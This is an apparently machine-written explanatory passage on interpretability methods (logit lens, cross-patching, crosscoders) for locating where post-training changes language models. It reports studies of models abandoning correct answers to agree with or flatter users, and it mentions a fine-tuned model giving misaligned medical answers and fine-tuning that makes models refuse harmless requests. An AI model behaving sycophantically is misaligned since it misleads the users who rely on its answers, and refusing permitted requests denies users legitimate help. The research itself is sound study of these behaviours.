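
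Suppose a user suggests a wrong answer to a question. In the base model, the question itself adds 2 to the margin of the right answer over the wrong one. One attention head, a part of a layer that copies information between token positions, picks up the user's opinion and takes 1 away. The right answer leads by 1, so the lens gives the wrong answer 27%. After post-training, the lens gives it 73%. At least three different changes could have caused this. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer:

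| | Opinion stated | Opinion stated, old head removed | No opinion stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| Old head three times as strong | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| New head added, twice as strong as the old one | 73% | 50% | 12% |
| Right answer no longer supported | 73% | 50% | 50% |

When the prompt includes the opinion, the reading rises by the same amount in all three cases. Removing the old head lets us distinguish the amplified mechanism from the other two, and using a prompt without the opinion lets us distinguish those two from each other.

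Fine-tuning a real model can both improve an existing mechanism and add to it. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B remembers which object is in which box. They found 72 attention heads that could do the task as well as the whole model, at 66% accuracy. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. In those versions, the same 72 heads alone reached 72% to 73%, so fine-tuning had improved the old mechanism. When they searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found 175 heads that included roughly all the old ones, so fine-tuning had apparently added to the mechanism as well.

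### The heads that carry a user's opinion

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (2026), Chen, Ying and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used multiple-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)".

They began with the logit lens, as *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) had. They compared only the four answer letters, so chance was 25%. Each letter's probability stayed near chance through layer 16. After that, the right answer's probability rose sharply when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the probability of that answer rose sharply instead.

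The opinion has an effect before layer 17, although the lens doesn't show one. Chen, Ying and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from a run without the opinion into a run with it, one layer at a time. This began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. In a control that swapped the letters of two answers and stated no opinion, copying had almost no effect before layer 17. So the opinion reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer, in a form that the lens can't decode.

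They then copied the output of one head at a time and measured

(Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

where Δ is the margin of the right answer over the user's answer in the patched run, the run with the opinion and the run without it. A result of 0 means that the head's output restored none of the lost margin, and 1 means that it restored all of it. Some heads at or below layer 16 mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Copying the outputs of the four strongest was enough to reduce the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%. Heads in later layers mattered in both experiments and seem to retrieve whichever answer the model gives.

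To find out whether post-training had created these heads, Chen, Ying and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both checkpoints:

| | Early heads, which carry the opinion | Late heads, which retrieve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the top ten | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation of effects between checkpoints | 0.68 | 0.96 |
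| Slope of instruct effects on base effects | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the top ten, instruct model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Post-training therefore seems to have amplified an existing mechanism for carrying opinions and left answer retrieval almost unchanged. Comparing only the two checkpoints' lens readings would probably first show a difference after layer 16, in the part of the process that training changed least.

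The size of the amplification is less certain. The ten early heads in the last two rows are the strongest in the instruct model, and heads picked for being strong in one model will usually look weaker in another. The slope of 1.33, which covers all the early heads, suggests a smaller increase. The instruct model was also prompted in its chat template and the base model in plain text, so part of the difference could come from the prompt format. The comparison covers only one pair of checkpoints and one kind of sycophancy.

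### How sycophantic the base models already were

Stronger opinion heads don't necessarily make the whole model easier to influence. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how far a claim in the prompt lowers the right answer's margin, an amount they call the push. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already responded to such claims and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. Post-training increased the push from credible sources in three families but left it about the same in the families built on Llama-3.1-8B.

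This can fit with the result for the heads, because the formula above divides by the push, which makes a head's score its share of the push. If a claim lowers the margin by 3 logits in both checkpoints, an average early head accounts for 0.15 logits of this in the base model and 0.35 in the instruct model. Other parts of the instruct model would then contribute less, and post-training would have concentrated the same total influence in fewer heads. This is only a possible explanation, because the two studies used different questions and wording.

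Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can understate a claim's influence. An answer changes only if the claim's push is larger than the right answer's lead. For example, a push of 3 changes the answer of a base model with a lead of 2, but not that of a post-trained model with a lead of 6. Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20, so the post-trained models changed fewer answers even when the claim influenced them just as much.

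The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. Most base models usually kept their answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its base model did. This looks more like a new behaviour. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the instruct model's response to such an objection relies on largely different heads, with only four of the top ten in common. They didn't run this test on the base model, so it is unclear whether post-training gave those heads this role or strengthened a role they already had.

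Another study contradicts part of this. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested five base models and their instruct versions with seven kinds of misleading cue. Llama-3.1-8B switched to the suggested wrong answer 11 times and its instruct version about 5,950 times. Three other families showed a similar pattern, but the base version of Qwen2.5 switched more often than its instruct version. A switch was counted only when the model answered correctly without the cue, so a base model that rarely answered correctly in this format would also have a low count.

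Gupta and colleagues also compared the hidden-state directions that separate giving in from resisting. In the four families other than Qwen, the base and instruct directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10, a mismatch similar to the one for refusal. They conclude that post-training both amplified and reoriented the direction. The same heads could still carry the opinion in both checkpoints, because a head can keep its role while writing its output in a different direction.

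Preference training often gets the blame for sycophancy, but the stage that matters depends on the test. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on every stage of three open models. One of these, Tülu 3, starts from Llama-3.1-8B:

| Sycophancy in Tülu 3 | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when the user objects | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
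| Agrees with the user's stated opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

DPO increased agreement with opinions but slightly reduced the other two kinds of sycophancy. Across all three models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. The top row seems to conflict with Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers, but the objections here included arguments and citations, not just "Are you sure?" A researcher who compared layer readings only between the base and final checkpoints of Tülu 3 could easily attribute to DPO changes that mostly happened during SFT.

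## Exchanging layers and activations to find where training acted

Plots of lens readings show the depth at which two checkpoints' predictions start to differ. The weights responsible may be in much earlier layers, as in the toxicity study, because a change can pass through many layers without affecting the lens readings.

Researchers can test which layers matter by running the early layers of one checkpoint, feeding the resulting hidden states into the late layers of the other, and measuring the output. This technique, called cross-patching, needs no adapter because the fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the base model and was trained from its weights.

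### Three causes of the same lens curves

In an invented model, the early layers write a signal into a coordinate that the readout ignores. The late layers multiply this signal by some strength and add the result to the margin of one word over another. In the base model, the signal and the strength are both 1, so the final margin is 1. After fine-tuning, it is 6. The table gives the final margin for every combination of early and late layers, under three possible causes:

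| What fine-tuning changed | Base early, base late | Base early, descendant late | Descendant early, base late | Descendant early, descendant late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from 1 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Strength from 1 to 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Signal from 1 to 3, strength from 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The lens readings are the same in all three cases. The margin is 0 in both checkpoints at the end of the early layers, then rises to 1 in the base model and 6 in the descendant. Someone comparing the plots would probably conclude that training acted on the late layers, even if it changed only the signal and left the late layers identical.

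The hybrids distinguish the three cases. If only the signal changed, exchanging the late layers has no effect. If only the strength changed, the descendant's late layers add 5 to the margin whichever model's early state they receive. If both changed, they add 1 when they receive the base model's early state and 3 when they receive the descendant's. The difference between those two effects, here 2, is the interaction, which is the part of the change that appears only when the descendant's late layers receive the descendant's early state.

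### Zhou's test at the first disagreement

Zhou (2026), in *Instruction Tuning Changes How Upstream State Conditions Late Readout*, applied this test to five base models and their instruction-tuned descendants: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each prompt, the steps were:

1. Give both checkpoints the same plain text and compare their most likely next tokens. While these agree, add the token to the text and continue.
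2. Stop at the first disagreement. After "What causes the seasons? Answer:" and three shared tokens, for instance, the top token was "axis" in OLMo 2's base model and "tilt" in its descendant.
3. Take the hidden states of each checkpoint at about 60% of the depth, at every position, and run them through the late layers of each checkpoint. This gives four runs.
4. In each run, compute the margin of the descendant's token over the base model's token.

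Let Y(state, layers) be this margin, with B for the base model and D for the descendant. Then

interaction = [Y(D, D) − Y(D, B)] − [Y(B, D) − Y(B, B)]

The test used 600 prompts, half conversational and half about formatting or safety. Replacing the base model's late layers with the descendant's added 0.76 logits when the layers received the base model's state and 2.44 when they received the descendant's. The difference between these effects, the interaction, was 1.68 logits, which multiplies the odds of the descendant's token by about 5.4. The interaction was positive in all five pairs, ranging from 1.25 logits in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral.

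The descendant's late layers have an effect of their own, but it is less than a third of their effect in the complete descendant. Measuring them only inside the descendant would give 2.44, and a researcher might attribute all of it to the late layers.

From base model to descendant, the margin rose by 4.99 logits in total. Running the descendant's late layers on the base model's early state accounts for 0.76 of this, and the interaction accounts for 1.68. The remaining 2.55 comes from running the base model's late layers on the descendant's early state. By this measure, changes in the first 60% of the network raise the margin more than changes in the rest, although the early state affects the margin through layers near the output.

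### Different descendants of one base model

Different kinds of training can produce very different interactions from the same base model. Zhou compared descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and found that, on maths prompts, the interaction was −0.15 logits for OpenMath2, a model fine-tuned on maths, and 1.67 logits for models trained to follow instructions. On instruction prompts, the interaction for the instruction-following models was 0.96 logits.

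On maths prompts, OpenMath2's late layers had a substantial effect, adding 3.43 logits when run on the base model's state and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own. The base model's early layers apparently already supply what these late layers need.

Zhou also continued pretraining the same base model, once on code and once on biomedical text. Both models got better at predicting text in their new field, but on the main prompts the interaction was −0.002 for the code model and +0.018 for the biomedical model, so further training doesn't always create the pattern. The biomedical model did show an interaction of 0.28 on biomedical prompts, so training other than instruction tuning can produce one.

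Zhou's explanation is that an instruction-following model must identify what kind of response a prompt calls for, and some late features are useful only after earlier layers have done this. Maths training may mostly improve how late layers use abilities the base model already had. This explanation is plausible, but the released models differ in many ways besides the subject of their training data.

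The released checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 don't establish which training stage is responsible for the effect. The SFT checkpoints already showed part of it and the DPO checkpoints were close to the final models, but each checkpoint also includes the changes from all earlier stages.

### Whether the hybrids can be trusted

An interaction can arise even when two models give identical outputs, as Models B and D do, the invented pair with swapped middle coordinates. On the base state (1, 0), both have a final margin of 2. In each hybrid, the coordinates are in the wrong order and the final margin is −2, so the interaction is [2 − (−2)] − [−2 − 2] = 8.

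A general mismatch of this kind is unlikely in the real models because undoing the best-fitting rotation between the checkpoints and changing the readout each barely changed the interaction, as described earlier.

Hybrids that work badly could also produce a positive interaction. Suppose the margin is −1.5 in the base model and +3.5 in the more confident descendant, and both hybrids are so damaged that their margin is 0. The descendant's late layers then raise the margin by 1.5 on the base model's state and by 3.5 on the descendant's state. The difference is an interaction of 2 that comes entirely from the damage.

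Zhou tested for this in two ways. Gradually blending one checkpoint's states into the other's made the effect grow smoothly, whereas a breakdown would more likely have caused a jump. Scrambled changes of the same size produced 0.31 times the real effect, which suggests that disturbance alone doesn't explain most of the interaction but might explain some of it.

The 1.68-logit interaction also comes from a special selection of tokens, the first ones where the two checkpoints disagree. At random later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. At positions before the models disagreed, it was only 3% as large for the same pair of tokens. An average over all tokens would therefore be much smaller than 1.68 logits.

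Depending on the family, 31% to 60% of first disagreements came at the first generated token, where the choice is often about how to open a reply. When Zhou used mostly factual and reasoning questions, with a slightly different set of models, the interaction was similar at 1.81 logits, but running the descendant's late layers on the base state now lowered the margin by 1.18. The size and sign of the late layers' separate effect depend on the prompts.

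Finally, every prompt was plain text, because exchanging states position by position requires identical tokens. The tuned models therefore ran without the chat template they normally get. The template accounted for about half of the unmatched convergence gap on the tuned models' text, so it could easily change the interaction as well.

Single tokens can still matter. On reasoning questions, forcing the descendant's token where the models disagreed raised the accuracy of later answers by 16 percentage points.

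### Answers that ignore what the model represents

Laubrock cross-patched models on a different kind of task, where the right answer is known and a probe can check whether the hidden states contain it. Six base models and their post-trained versions classified German texts as written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored the answers and the probes by d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when human texts score as more AI-like than AI texts.

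The probes did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper texts and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were mostly near chance and sometimes clearly below it. Post-trained Qwen3 8B, for example, scored −1.01 on the newspaper texts. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. (Simple classifiers based on word counts matched or beat the probes, so the states contained ordinary clues of vocabulary and style rather than some deep recognition of AI text.)

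Two models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, had released checkpoints after every training stage and a clear change to trace. On the textbook summaries, both lost sensitivity during SFT. Laubrock then exchanged their lower layers, an operation the study calls model stitching. The table shows d′ for Apertus, which has 32 layers. It also includes a second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China":

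| Task and number of lower layers exchanged | Base throughout | Base below, SFT above | SFT below, base above | SFT throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, 8 layers | 0.43 | 0.59 | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Negated statements, 8 layers | −0.87 | 4.15 | 1.21 | 4.15 |
| Negated statements, 12 layers | −0.87 | 1.33 | 4.15 | 4.15 |

Replacing the base model's lowest eight layers with those of the SFT model removed its sensitivity to authorship, even though the other 24 layers were unchanged. In the reverse swap, eight base layers below 24 SFT layers preserved the sensitivity. In OLMo 2, taking the first six layers from the SFT model removed the sensitivity completely, while taking the first 16 from the base model preserved it. The weights responsible for the change are therefore mainly in the early layers.

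The sizes of the effects are less reliable. The hybrid that scored −0.50 scored lower than both of its parents, and a hybrid with only the first SFT layer reached +0.73, higher than both. On factual statements, which the models judged well, hybrids stayed close to their parents, so exchanging layers doesn't generally disrupt the models. But small disturbances matter more when a judgment is near chance, as it was for authorship. On the short chat messages, eight SFT layers did not reproduce the effect in either model, and it appeared only with 16.

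### Where in the prompt the change is

Every token position has a hidden state, and exchanging all of them at once can't show which positions matter. Laubrock therefore also copied states between checkpoints at selected positions of a single layer.

At layer 16, replacing the SFT version of Apertus's states for the text with the base model's had no effect, with a d′ of −0.11 compared with −0.04. Replacing its states for the question and answer cue after the text raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level, and the reverse exchange removed the base model's sensitivity. In both Apertus and OLMo 2, the positions after the text accounted for the difference between versions from layer 14 onward. In lower layers, the text's states accounted for up to about half of the difference, or slightly more, in Apertus and none of it in OLMo 2, while the instruction before the text contributed in both.

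This is compatible with a cause in the early layers, because the same weights process every position. Changed weights in layer 5 can alter what information moves from the text to the question's positions, and every later layer at those positions receives the result. Copying the states at those positions at layer 16 transfers all the information accumulated there by that layer. Laubrock notes that the exchange locates the difference at that layer but doesn't identify the computation that produced it.

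Probes moved between checkpoints show a similar pattern. They lost little accuracy at the text positions, but at the last position the drop grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 d′ in the upper third of the network.

### Negated statements

Post-training can also correct a model's answers. A probe classified every negated statement correctly in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, but the models' answers scored only 0.80 and −0.88. After SFT, they scored 3.36 and 4.54, the highest possible value for that set.

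The base models seem to have ignored the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements like "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to negated ones. In both base models, the probe systematically labelled true negated statements as false and false ones as true. After SFT, it labelled most of them correctly.

In Apertus, the repair came mainly from layers 9 to 16 (see table), which are later than the layers responsible for the loss for authorship. In OLMo 2, the repair remained when base layers replaced the first eight layers of the SFT model, but disappeared when they replaced the first 16.

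The improvement first appeared at different positions in the two models. In OLMo 2, copying only the SFT model's states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could use the new encoding without being changed. In Apertus, copying the statement's states never transferred more than 23%, while copying the states at later positions transferred 96% by layer 10. The same contrast appeared when the statement came before the question, so SFT had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement even before the question appears.

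To test whether training data can set the direction of such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. Adding the judgments raised d′ on the separate newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18, because the model learned to use information it already represented. It used the same information on the chat messages, where the features that mark AI-written news were misleading, and d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58.

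Training on random labels also changed the encoding at the last position. On the newspaper texts, the loss from moving a probe there rose from 0.22 to 0.86 d′. But the score for the model's answers stayed at −0.06 d′, so the encoding at the position where the model answers can change a lot without changing how well it answers.

### Exchanging the stored prompt

Another way to split a model is by time, into processing the prompt and writing the answer. While generating text, a model keeps a cache of keys and values, the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune three "base" models, which were already instruction-tuned, on 12 tasks each. They then swapped caches between the base models and their fine-tuned descendants, in both directions.

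Habits of style, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly transferred when the base model used its own weights to generate an answer from the fine-tuned model's cache of the prompt. Skills such as turning a sentence into a formal structure mostly didn't transfer, so they depend on the fine-tuned weights during generation.

Harmful dispositions fell in between. A version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. When the original model used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer, its rate rose to 4.8%.

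Most of the effect came from a few positions, mainly tokens in the system prompt and chat template. These tokens were identical in every training example, which may be why fine-tuning concentrated so much of its effect there. For behaviours that depend on these tokens, a lens reading at an answer token could differ between two checkpoints mainly because attention retrieves different information from the prompt. But the fine-tuned models relied less on their caches when trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

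### How the results fit late-layer readings

In the convergence gap study, exchanging late MLP blocks had the largest effect on how late in the network predictions settled, but Zhou warned that this doesn't make those blocks self-contained. The cross-patching results justify the warning. Late layers express much of what instruction tuning changed, but most of their effect requires a state already changed in earlier layers. Laubrock's results are consistent with this, since the exchanges in the lower half of the network decided the outcome.

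The layer ranges also conflict less than the words "early" and "late" suggest, because Zhou's early state includes everything up to about 60% of the depth, and so all the layers that Laubrock found responsible.

The studies differ on what the late layers add by themselves. In Zhou's test, the descendant's late layers raised the margin even when they were given the base model's state. The layers above 16 added nothing in the negation task, where Apertus with 16 base layers below and SFT layers above scored −0.94, about the same as the base model.

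Part of this difference may come from the tasks. Zhou examined open-ended replies, where the choice is often between two acceptable wordings, while Laubrock asked for one of two fixed words. The measures also differ. If late layers doubled every margin, Zhou's result would double, but Laubrock's d′ would stay the same because it depends only on how the texts are ranked. The post-trained models' log-odds varied far more from text to text than the base models' did, and the late layers could have contributed to this without affecting Laubrock's scores.

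### Describing the change with crosscoders

Exchanging layers can locate a change, but it doesn't show what the changed states represent. Researchers use crosscoders for this. A crosscoder is a separately trained network that describes both checkpoints' states on the same text with one shared list of features:

h_B ≈ Σ f_j b_j and h_D ≈ Σ f_j d_j

Here f_j is how active feature j is, and b_j and d_j are its directions in the base model and the descendant. The formulas omit a constant vector for each model. If b_j is close to zero, the feature seems to exist only in the descendant.

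*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that the original training method often makes this mistake about features that both models share. The method penalises the length of every direction to keep descriptions simple. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the base model's state, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Including the vector would add a penalty of 0.1 but reduce the squared error by only 0.04, so training sets its length to zero.

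The method can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model, because two directions incur the same penalty as a shared pair. In Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat model, and most of them failed a check for these errors. The BatchTopK version, which limits the number of active features without penalising length, largely avoided both kinds of error.

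The remaining chat features were easy to interpret. Some responded to harmful requests, others to false statements by the user, and 40% were active mainly on chat template tokens. To test their effect, Minder and colleagues fed the base model's middle-layer state into the chat model's later layers and replaced the part the crosscoder could describe with the chat model's version. This reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's output by 59% over full answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start. A crosscoder still can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.

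Narrow fine-tuning causes the opposite problem, because a crosscoder can miss a small change that hardly affects its overall error. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a training objective for the difference between the two checkpoints' states. On ten fine-tuned models, this method recovered features that could strengthen or weaken the trained behaviour. It matched but didn't surpass simpler methods that work directly with activation differences.

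*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends using crosscoders as a first step, then rigorously validating their findings with other methods. Cross-patching can provide some of that validation. In three of Zhou's model families, removing 200 features from the last two or three layers reduced the interaction at those layers by 26% to 48%, while removing random features didn't reduce it. Copying the same features' activations from the descendant into the hybrid with the base model's early state recovered 0.49 logits, only about 8% of the margin the hybrid lacked.
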